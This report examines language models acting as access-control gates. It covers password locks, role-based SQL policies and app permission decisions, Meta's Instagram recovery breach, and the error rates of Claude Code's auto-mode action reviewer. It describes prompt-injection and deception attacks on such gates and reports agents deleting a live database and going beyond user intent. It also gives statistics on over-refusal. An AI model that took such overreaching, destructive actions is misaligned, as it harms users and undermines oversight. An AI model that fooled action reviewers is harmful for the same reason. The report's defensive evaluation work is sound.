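A password lock trained into a model's weights gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well at a task only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password. They locked skills rather than facts, but a company that publishes its model's weights should probably expect retraining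 to unlock facts too.

### Can training close the gap?

The best argument for training is that a gate doesn't have to be perfect. A single guess at a random four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, so cash machines limit the number of guesses. Astra's failure rate on direct attacks is also one in 10,000 (0.01%). If developers can keep the rate that low without turning away honest users, a model gate that locks after a few failed attempts might be good enough for many purposes.

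Some evidence also suggests that the training teaches more than a list of known attacks. Wallace and colleagues improved password protection without training on attempts to extract passwords. GPT-5 Mini-R's score on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, although its training tasks were simple exercises with words, formats and PINs. In the NEVAN audit, many of the newest flagship models kept the code secret, while most older models from the same families disclosed it. A developer with a good automated attacker can also keep producing new training examples for as long as it is willing to pay for the computing.

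But the two rates of one in 10,000 mean different things. If a PIN is random, no choice of guess improves a thief's odds, so the rate holds for every thief. Astra's rate is an average over the attacks that one family of attackers produced. A different attacker could succeed more often, and one who finds a weakness can use it every time. Nasr and colleagues found this pattern in defences that fixed attacks had almost never beaten.

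A perfect test score doesn't show that a model will resist every attack. If a model resists all of n attacks drawn at random from a collection, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for that collection is about 3/n. After 300 attacks with no failures, the true rate could still be 1%. This limit doesn't apply to attacks unlike those in the collection. Claude Opus 4 scored 100% on password protection in the joint evaluation, but its successor, Opus 4.1, revealed its code in the NEVAN audit.

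Guo and colleagues trained a model to attack their own model, GPT-5 Mini-R, which they kept fixed. They reversed the rewards in IH-Challenge, so the attacker earned a point whenever GPT-5 Mini-R broke a rule. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as training went on. The output monitor slowed this rise.

A developer can respond to this by training the defending model further, and Guo and colleagues suggest training attacker and defender together. That may well produce much stronger models. But a deployed model stays the same until its next update, while attackers can keep learning from it. Training therefore seems likely to keep making attacks harder without giving the owner a measure of how hard they have become.

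This training also can't correct a mistake in the software that assigns the ranks. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to any text under a high-ranking label, whoever wrote it. For example, if an application copies a customer's display name into its system prompt, a customer can write an instruction in the name field, and the model will have been trained to put that instruction first.

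## Deciding who may see or use what

Checking a password means comparing two strings, but applying an access policy requires working out from the rules what a particular person may see. Many policies still have one right answer for every request, so researchers can calculate it with ordinary code and compare it with the model's answer. Other decisions, such as whether a phone app should get someone's location, depend on that person's preferences.

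### A policy with two roles and one restricted column

In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles, such as nurse or auditor, and people get them through their role. Suppose a company has a database table called employees with three columns, and two roles with different rights to read it:

| Role | Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Receptionist | Yes | Yes | No |

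Staff ask questions in English, and a language model translates them into SQL. The model receives the question, the user's role, the policy and a description of the table. It must return either a query or a fixed refusal such as "Access Denied".

If the payroll officer asks for the average salary in each department, the model should return `SELECT department, AVG(salary) FROM employees GROUP BY department`. If the receptionist asks the same question, it should return the refusal. If either of them asks who works in Sales, it should return a query. The rule is:

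permit the request if (columns the query needs) ⊆ (columns the role may read)

A query can use columns that it doesn't display. If the receptionist asks who earns the most in Sales, the answer is only a name, but the database has to sort by salary to find it, so the model should refuse.

The rule also doesn't stop people from working out a restricted value from permitted ones. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, give the example of a user who can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. Their tests and the others on database roles described here don't cover this kind of leak.

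### How well models apply database policies

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, started from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases with English questions and matching SQL queries. They added four roles to each of 233 databases, ranging from one that can read everything to one that can read very little, which produced about 55,000 test queries. The permissions are synthetic, because software chose the visible tables and columns at random. A program then worked out which queries each role could run.

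The researchers compared three designs. In the one-step design, a single model receives everything and either writes the query or refuses. In the two-step design, one model writes the query without access to the policy, and a second model checks the query against it. The third design uses a model fine-tuned (trained further) on Spider examples with the right decisions.

They scored the refusals by precision and recall, which give two error rates:

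- forbidden queries let through = 1 − recall
- refusals that were wrong = 1 − precision

The second divides by all refusals instead of all rightful requests, so it is not the false reject rate. The table shows results for models given no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model and design | Spider: forbidden queries let through | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: forbidden queries let through | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
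|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | 29.2% | 8.8% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, two steps | 13.8% | 10.7% | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one step | 42.3% | 6.5% | 17.0% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two steps | 12.4% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 7.8% | 16.1% | 24.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral 7B, one step | 43.9% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, two steps | 15.8% | 9.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
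| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% | 43.8% |

The two-step design helped all three models, but GPT-4o-mini did the checking for all of them, which probably explains part of the gain for the smaller two. When Mistral 7B checked GPT-4o-mini's Spider queries instead, it let through only 5% of the forbidden ones, but 48% of its refusals were wrong. The two-step design was less safe with a small version of DeepSeek R1, which let through 13.2% of forbidden Spider queries in two steps, compared with 8.1% in one.

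Fine-tuned Mistral performed best on Spider, the collection it had trained on. On BIRD, it let through more forbidden queries than the two-step design, and nearly half of its refusals were wrong. It seems to have learned Spider's databases and policies better than it learned how to apply policies in general.

Every design performed worse with long policies. The shortest group of BIRD policies averaged about 2,700 characters and the longest about 22,700. With GPT-4o-mini in the two-step design, wrong refusals rose from 14% of all refusals with short policies to 47% with long ones.

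The paper also reports that this design's leakage rate, its term for the share of forbidden queries let through, rose from 5.5% to 33%. But its recall score for long policies implies that only 2.6% were let through. For GPT-4o-mini, the leakage figures are consistent with the share of all queries wrongly refused, so the paper may have mislabelled the column. If so, long policies made the gate wrongly refuse more queries but did not make it leak more.

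Klisura and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess (2025), a synthetic benchmark of permissions in large organisations. The model receives a user's permissions and a request, and must say whether the user has full, partial or no access. Harder levels combine more permissions. When it answered in one step, the model correctly identified no cases of full access at the medium or hard level. A two-step version did slightly better, but its average score over the three answers at the hard level was only 0.25 out of 1.

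Nobody tried to deceive the models in either test, so the errors come from ordinary requests. The models are fairly old and mostly small.

### Newer models on harder databases

Fei and colleagues tested larger models from 2025 on Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which has more complicated databases and includes requests to change data. A language model wrote the roles and policies for each database, and at least three of four human reviewers had to approve them. The questions were again ordinary, with no attempt at deception.

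In the table, a violation is a query that the model wrote when it should have refused, or one that used a forbidden column. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the role permits. Both rates are shares of all requests.

| Model | Spider: violations / over-refusals | BIRD: violations / over-refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations / over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |
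| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1% / 2.4% | 8.8% / 1.4% | 26.8% / 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% / 10.4% | 29.7% / 5.1% | 25.4% / 12.2% |

The over-refusal figures look low partly because they are percentages of all requests. Only about 24% of the LiveSQLBench requests were rightful, so GPT-5 refused roughly 19% of the rightful ones and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly 36%.

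The violation figures overstate how much data would leak. On BIRD, about 65% of the violations by GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, were queries that used only permitted columns. The model should have refused, but it answered a somewhat different question from the one the user asked. This misleads the user without exposing restricted data.

Leaving the forbidden columns out of the description given to the model raised GPT-5 mini's violation rate on BIRD from 12.7% to 26.8%, because the model guessed at the missing columns or used permitted ones instead. But the number of violating queries that would have returned the right data fell from 43 to 30 per run of 1,534 questions. Hiding the columns therefore reduced leaks somewhat but made the answers less trustworthy.

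Fine-tuning was less successful here than in the Spider results of Klisura and colleagues. After training on Spider, Llama 3 SQLCoder 8B, a small model that specialises in writing queries, refused 91% of forbidden Spider requests, up from almost none. But it also refused nearly 40% of permitted requests (20.4% of all requests), up from zero. Fei and colleagues conclude that the model had become biased towards refusing.

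### Policies that ordinary code can already apply

In *LLMAC* (Zisad and Hasan, 2026), a fine-tuned Mistral 7B makes access decisions for a homework system and explains them. Seven written rules govern the system. For example, a teacher can grade homework only after at least two reviews. Only the author can replace homework, and only before submission. A program generated 10,000 records from these rules, and the model trained on a tenth of them.

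The model got 98.5% of the test decisions right. The paper compares this with 14.5% for role-based access control, 27.5% for a scheme in which owners grant access, and 58.5% for one that uses attributes of the user and the item. The comparison makes conventional access control look worse than it is, because the versions tested left out conditions that the seven rules require. None of them made a correct decision about grading, although counting two reviews takes one line of code. The answer key came from a program that applied the seven rules, so ordinary code with the same rules would score 100%.

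The explanations are also less useful than they sound. In one published example, the model refuses a submission because the homework was "already submitted or user not the author". Ordinary code could report which problem it was. Zisad and Hasan leave prompt injection to future work, so the 98.5% figure applies only to requests that weren't written to deceive the model.

Synthetic test data can also make the task easier than it is in practice. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) used synthetic requests and requests adapted from an existing data set. In one setup, a pair of Llama 3.1 8B models wrongly granted 3% and wrongly refused 2% of the synthetic requests. With the adapted requests, these rates were 16% and 24%.

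*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test. Part of it uses 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that apply written access rules. The researchers used the programs' decisions as the correct answers. They tested three models, separately and in combinations that approve a request only if every model in the combination approves it.

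| Gate | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests not approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 | 179 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 181 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 119 |

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 99.1% of the time. Its one wrongful approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. None of the models in the database tests did this well, although these examples are public and may have been in Qwen's training data. Adding Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, prevented that error but blocked another 171 permitted requests.

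Even so, if a policy is already in a form that OpenFGA or Cedar can apply, a model can at best match the program's decisions, and Qwen3.5-27B made 11 errors that the program would not have made. Only requests that a program can't evaluate could justify using a model as the gate.

### When users try to deceive the model

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) is one of the few access tests that include deception. It generates databases of invented employees and asks models about them. Only an employee, their supervisor and the human resources department may see that employee's data. Some requests are honest, some are malicious, and some use prompts designed to extract data. None of the models followed the rules consistently, even in a simplified version of the test, though xAI's Grok-2 did best.

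*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) used 10,500 questions to run the same benchmark on newer models, including GPT-5 nano. The benchmark grades each answer as correct, as having a format or accuracy error, or as a wrong access decision, which can be either an unauthorised disclosure or a refusal to someone entitled to the data. An owner who wants to know how often deception works therefore needs separate figures for these two access errors, counted only on malicious requests.

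Qwen3.5-27B's high accuracy does not fill this gap, because a model can apply a policy correctly to honest requests and still accept a false claim about who is asking. Ordinary code avoids part of the problem by taking the user's role from the login system, so nothing the user writes in the chat can change it.

### Phone permissions and personal preference

No policy determines whether a particular person should share their photos with a particular app, so people decide for themselves, often carelessly. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich and Huawei, tested whether a model could decide for them.

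The researchers recruited 307 people in the US and the UK. Each wrote a privacy statement, a short description of what they were willing to share and why. They then decided whether 14 popular apps should get access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. This produced 14,682 decisions on 111 requests. Most requests named only the app and the permission, but 27 also described a situation, such as pressing a button to call a driver.

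Twelve of these situations had an expected answer. In six, the app needed access to do what the user wanted, so the expected answer was to allow it. In the other six, which the study calls sensitive, the app had no good reason to ask for access, so the expected answer was to deny it.

The researchers first tested six models without the privacy statements. The models agreed with the majority of participants on 75% to 86% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 agreed most often. All six models allowed every essential request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also denied all six sensitive requests, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 denied only three. The majority of participants denied four.

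Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of how well a model would serve a particular person. Without participants' privacy statements, Mistral Medium 3 agreed with one participant on only 27% of their decisions and with another on 91%. The researchers therefore gave each participant's statement to GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 and ran the requests again.

This helped only slightly, raising GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions from 66.5% to 70.4% and Mistral's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The change in agreement for individual participants ranged from a rise of 55 percentage points to a fall of 33. Agreement rose most for people who had strong views and acted on them. Some of the people whose agreement fell had written a permissive statement and then denied most requests, or the reverse.

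### Why following preferences can be less safe

Participants denied only 55% of the apps' sensitive requests, although none of them were justified. A model that follows the preferences of someone who shares too much will also share too much.

On the sensitive requests, Mistral allowed access that the participant had denied in 4.4% of decisions without the participants' statements and 8.8% with them. These participants had chosen to deny access, so their statements presumably made them sound more permissive than they were.

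For most requests, though, the statements made the models more cautious. Across all requests, the share that GPT-4o allowed against the participant's decision fell from 16.4% to 10.4%, and Mistral's share fell from 10.1% to 6.4%. A designer could keep most of this benefit by letting a statement make the model stricter, but never looser, on requests that an app has no reason to make. The study did not test this rule.

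Agreement with a person's first decision is also an imperfect measure, because people change their minds. Participants reviewed some of GPT-4o's decisions together with its reasons, including 611 cases where they had originally disagreed with the model about whether to allow access. They then preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases, rejected it in 42% and were unsure about the rest. They accepted the model's choice 60% of the time when it denied access that they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it allowed access that they had denied.

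This suggests that a cautious model can help people notice requests they should have refused. But people saw the model's decision and its argument together, and Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right in these cases or merely persuasive.

### Leaving uncertain decisions to the user

Some providers reveal the probability of each token, so the owner of a model gate can adjust how confident the model must be. The system could then decide only when the model meets that threshold, and otherwise ask the user.

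Groschupp and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. When they required a probability of 100% to allow access but only 50% to deny it, the model decided 64.3% of the requests and never allowed anything that the participant had denied. In about 30% of its decisions, it denied something the participant had allowed.

The figures imply that it hardly ever allowed anything at this setting. Participants denied about 55.5% of all requests. GPT-4o allowed 10.4% against their decisions and denied 19.2% against their decisions, so its denials came to:

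55.5% − 10.4% + 19.2% = 64.3%

This equals the share of requests that the model decided, so almost all its decisions must have been denials. The gate made no false accepts because it left practically every approval to the user. That could still be a sensible design, since it would spare people many decisions, though users would have to override many unwanted refusals. But it doesn't show that a model can safely approve requests by itself.

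Whether the method works also depends on the model. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with its decision. GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship, and GPT-5's probabilities were not available.

These results do not show how well a model would resist apps that try to trick it. The apps in the study ask for more access than they need, but they do not hide instructions on the screen or make false claims in their descriptions to influence the decision. A real app's developer would have a motive to do both, and would control much of the text that the model uses to decide.

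### Where a model adds something to a rule table

A rule table needs facts in a fixed form, such as a role, a column name or a number of reviews. But the facts that decide a request often exist only in ordinary writing. For example, a manager may send a message giving an employee permission to issue a refund, then withdraw that permission in another message.

Jing and colleagues tested such cases with 50 invented scenarios. Each scenario has four versions, which share the same request but differ in the evidence of permission. The request should be approved in two versions and refused in the other two, so a model that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 versions and all agreed on 186.

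Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard made the right decision in all 160 test cases. NVIDIA's Nemotron approved 58 of the 80 forbidden requests. When Qwen3.5-27B ran with different settings and answered without reasoning first, it also wrongly refused five or six of the 80 lawful requests in each run.

How the system asks for a decision also matters. When Qwen3.5-9B had to set out the policy requirements and evidence along with its decision, its output was unusable in at least 117 of the 160 cases. The software blocked those requests, so hardly any forbidden ones got through, but it completed only 10 to 13 of the 80 lawful ones. Forcing the output into a fixed format made it usable, and the software then completed 68 or 69 of the lawful requests.

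A good model is useful here mostly because it can interpret a manager's message, which a rule table can't. The researchers also put the facts of the scenarios into a fixed form and wrote 50 short rules, one per scenario. Ordinary code then reproduced all 198 labels that the rules could settle. The other two labels depended on who had to issue an approval.

A model could therefore extract the facts, and code could apply the rule to them. A wrong fact would still produce a wrong decision, and anyone who can forge the manager's message could still mislead the model. But the model could not misapply the rule, and an auditor could see which fact it got wrong.

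Models can also help by drafting the rules. A person can review and test a draft before it affects anyone, which is impossible when a model makes each decision as it comes up. In *Reparo* (2026), models wrote policies from the contents of software projects, and separate programs applied them. The resulting decisions matched the expected ones 98.2% to 99.6% of the time for policies written in OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Agreement was lower for languages whose decisions depend on more conditions.

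Access policies drafted by models need careful review because models tend to grant too much access. *RAISE* (2026) checked whether policies written by models gave people more or less access than intended. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive access and 20.3% of the checks for insufficient access. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively. Reviewers should look hardest for permissions that nobody needs, because people with too little access will usually complain, while those with too much may never notice.

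## Approving actions in deployed products

Wrongly approving an action may cause irreversible damage, such as a deleted database. Widely used products now involve models in these decisions anyway. In the spring of 2026, strangers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. The same year, Anthropic and OpenAI added features to their coding tools that let a model approve commands instead of the user.

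### The Instagram account-recovery failure

High Touch Support was Meta's AI-assisted tool for people who could not get into their Instagram accounts. They could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains what went wrong. Before sending a link, the system should have applied this rule:

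send the link only if (address the user supplied) = (address on the account)

A bug kept the system from making this comparison properly. When someone supplied an address unconnected to the account, the system sent the link there instead of rejecting the request. That person could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

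Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, so strangers may have been able to use the flaw for more than six weeks. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May, and attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official in the US Space Force.

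The attackers said their method failed against every account with a second factor, which agrees with Meta's letter. The second factor worked because it did not depend on the comparison that failed. Krebs on Security says that even codes sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attackers.

Meta disabled the tool the same day, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link the code had produced. It also required the owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate again. It promised to repair the comparison before relaunching the tool, so that the check would come before any password reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

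The repaired check will also turn away some rightful owners, because someone who has lost both their password and their old email account can't pass it. Many such people will probably use a tool for locked-out users, so Meta has a reason to want a flexible recovery process. In a New York Times story, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, Isaac and Tan (2026) report the company's claim that automated agents raised the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada by 30% in a year. We can't calculate an error rate from that figure or the number of hijacked accounts without knowing how many requests the tool received.

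### Was the model at fault?

In its letter, Meta says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Press reports put more of the blame on the chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot into giving them control of people's accounts. Ian Goldin, a security researcher, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, can be persuaded and tricked.

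These explanations imply different faults. If the attackers tricked the chatbot, the model was the gate. It was supposed to distinguish account owners from impostors, and a false story led it to accept an impostor. The remedy would be a model that is harder to deceive, or stricter instructions. If Meta's explanation is right, ordinary code was the gate and the model only passed requests to it. A better model would not have supplied the missing comparison, and a web form connected to the same code would have let the same people in.

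Meta's explanation of the immediate cause seems more likely. Isaac and Tan report that the attackers only had to ask, and they would have needed a trick if there had been a safeguard to get around. The explanation also fits the planned repair, which is to ordinary code. But Meta's letter includes no code or logs that would let an outsider confirm it.

The phrase "functioned as intended" is still too favorable. It can be true only if Meta never intended the assistant to question an unfamiliar address. In that case, Meta let anyone who opened a chat start a password reset, with only one check protecting the account. When that check failed, the only protection left was two-factor authentication, which many owners had not turned on.

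### The two counts of affected accounts

Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them residents of the state. In its Nebraska letter, which covers 37 people, Meta says it counted users who had their passwords reset through the tool, did not have two-factor authentication, and had accounts that an unauthorised person probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because the owners may have made some of the logins. If Meta used the same method for the national total, 20,225 is an upper bound too. The newsletter *this week in security* reported it as "at least 20,225", which treats the figure as a lower bound.

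*Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (Android Authority, 2026) gives a higher figure, taken from a New York Times report by Isaac and Tan that cites internal Meta documents. According to those documents, the incident affected roughly 34,000 accounts, but attackers breached only 20,000 of them and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

The two counts are therefore compatible. Neither article explains what happened to the other 14,000 or so accounts. Some may have had a second factor that stopped the attacker after the password reset, and for others the link may never have been used. Android Authority's headline wrongly counts all 34,000 as exposed, though the article's text makes the distinction correctly.

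### Why coding tools let a model approve commands

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by editing files and running commands. Some commands can delete data or send it to another computer, so coding tools have usually asked the user for permission before a risky step. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent that was reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups.

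Asking for permission protects users only if they consider each request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users also began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off, which stops the requests altogether.

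OpenAI found the same problem among its own staff. A sizeable minority had told the company's coding tool, Codex, to allow every command that begins with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). This rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can do nearly everything the user can.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review.

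Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

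The survey relies on self-reports from a non-random sample of developers, and it can't show how many of the hasty approvals were mistakes. Still, it suggests that a permission request is a weaker safeguard than it looks, even for experienced users.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses fixed rules to let routine actions through and a reviewing model to decide on the rest. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

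Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. By mid-November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted sessions still started with manual approval.

### Anthropic's first error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports rates for both false rejects and false accepts. In a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees' work, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than the user wanted. It also let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data elsewhere.

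The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from nine failures in only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, either because an employee denied them or because someone flagged them later. Actions that nobody noticed may be harder for a model to recognise too.

The reviewing model works in two stages, and Anthropic published the error rates for each. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one blocks. Together, they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The first check alone would have been more secure, but users would have faced about 20 times as many wrongful blocks.

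Even a low false reject rate adds up in long sessions. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996^26). Anthropic mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the feature is useful, but mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure.

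### People and a model judging the same commands

Anthropic's August announcement includes a direct comparison with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

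The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while the testers blocked six that the model allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
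| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A rule requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the model blocked alone. For commands this obvious, adding a reviewer who behaves like these testers would barely improve security and would bring back all the interruptions.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in the session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor performance, because they approved most of the dangerous commands even early in the session.

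The study's setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not risking their own projects or their employer's data, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers are often careless with their own work too, but it does not suggest that they would approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

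Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the model may have missed the same one or two every time and caught the rest. The 89% would then depend heavily on which commands the company chose. The figure would be much more informative if the commands had been varied.

The study also did not measure false rejects, since every scored command was dangerous. The 0.4% rate can't substitute for that measurement, because it comes from an earlier version and different commands. Anthropic strengthened the feature in the meantime, which may have changed both error rates.

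Despite these limits, a gap as large as 13.6% to 89% is good evidence that a model is better than an inattentive person at noticing an obviously dangerous command. It is little evidence about how a model compares with a careful reviewer who knows the project, or about how well it catches a command that is dangerous only because of what the user meant.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for harm. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

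This comparison involves real projects but is weaker in other respects. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode led the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, its percentage would fall even if it prevented nothing.

### Why an independent test found 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous instructions. Its 128 prompts covered routine maintenance of software systems, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. The user's goal was always clear, but a prompt might not specify which or how many objects the agent should change, or how risky the setting was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something.

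Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, auto mode blocked 27 and allowed 115. Of the authorised actions, it blocked 22 and allowed 89. The two error rates are:

- false accept rate = 115 ÷ (27 + 115) = 81.0%
- false reject rate = 22 ÷ (22 + 89) = 19.8%

The 95% confidence interval for the false accept rate runs from 73.8% to 87.4%, so chance can't explain the difference from Anthropic's 17%.

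Part of the difference comes from actions that the model never reviewed. Fixed rules let 93 of the 253 actions through without review, and the study still counted the unauthorised ones as false accepts. On the 160 actions that the model did review, the false accept rate was 70.3% and the false reject rate was 31.9%. These rates imply that the model reviewed 91 unauthorised actions and approved 64 of them. The fixed rules let through another 51. (Machine Heart treats all 93 unreviewed actions as false accepts, but the counts imply that only 51 were.) Even if the model had made no mistakes, the false accept rate would therefore have been 36% (51 of 142 unauthorised actions).

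The larger reason is that the cases were harder. In Anthropic's August study, the danger was clear from the text of the command. Ji and colleagues put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, so whether the same kind of command was acceptable depended on its target. A model that reliably recognises danger may still be unable to tell which target the user meant.

Anthropic had found this weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. According to Machine Heart, the model in the independent test blocked 9.2% of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones.

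The table puts the results together. The second and third rows cover only one kind of error, because those tests contained no permitted actions.

| Test cases | Who or what decided | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases and 10,000 ordinary actions | First version of auto mode | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode, August 2026 | 11.0% | not measured |
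| The same 1,053 commands | Paid testers | 86.4% | not measured |
| 253 actions under ambiguous instructions | Auto mode, April 2026 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

None of these figures is the rate a particular user should expect. Ordinary work must contain many cases that are easier than those in the ambiguous test, because few people would keep using a tool that blocked one in five of their legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But someone who often gives an agent loose instructions about shared systems should probably expect a false-accept rate above 17%.

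The test also had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better on the same 253 actions. The user has one advantage over any reviewer in knowing which target they meant, but this helps only if they notice that the agent has chosen a different one.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* shows how often agents make mistakes when instructions are ambiguous and nobody reviews their actions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave five combinations of agent and model 2,208 prompts based on 69 maintenance tasks. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Warnings that the action could affect shared or live systems hardly made them less likely to act.

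The researchers connect their three kinds of ambiguity to a standard NIST model of access control, in which an authorisation decision depends on who is asking, the action, the object and the circumstances. An instruction such as "delete the old one" doesn't specify the object. No gate can reliably decide whether the user authorised a deletion when the user hasn't said what to delete, so the right response is often to ask, which isn't an option in a test that allows only "approve" or "block".

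### Tests with attackers

In the examples so far, the dangerous actions came from agents that misjudged their task or from researchers who inserted them. An attacker can also use prompt injection to try to make an agent act against its user.

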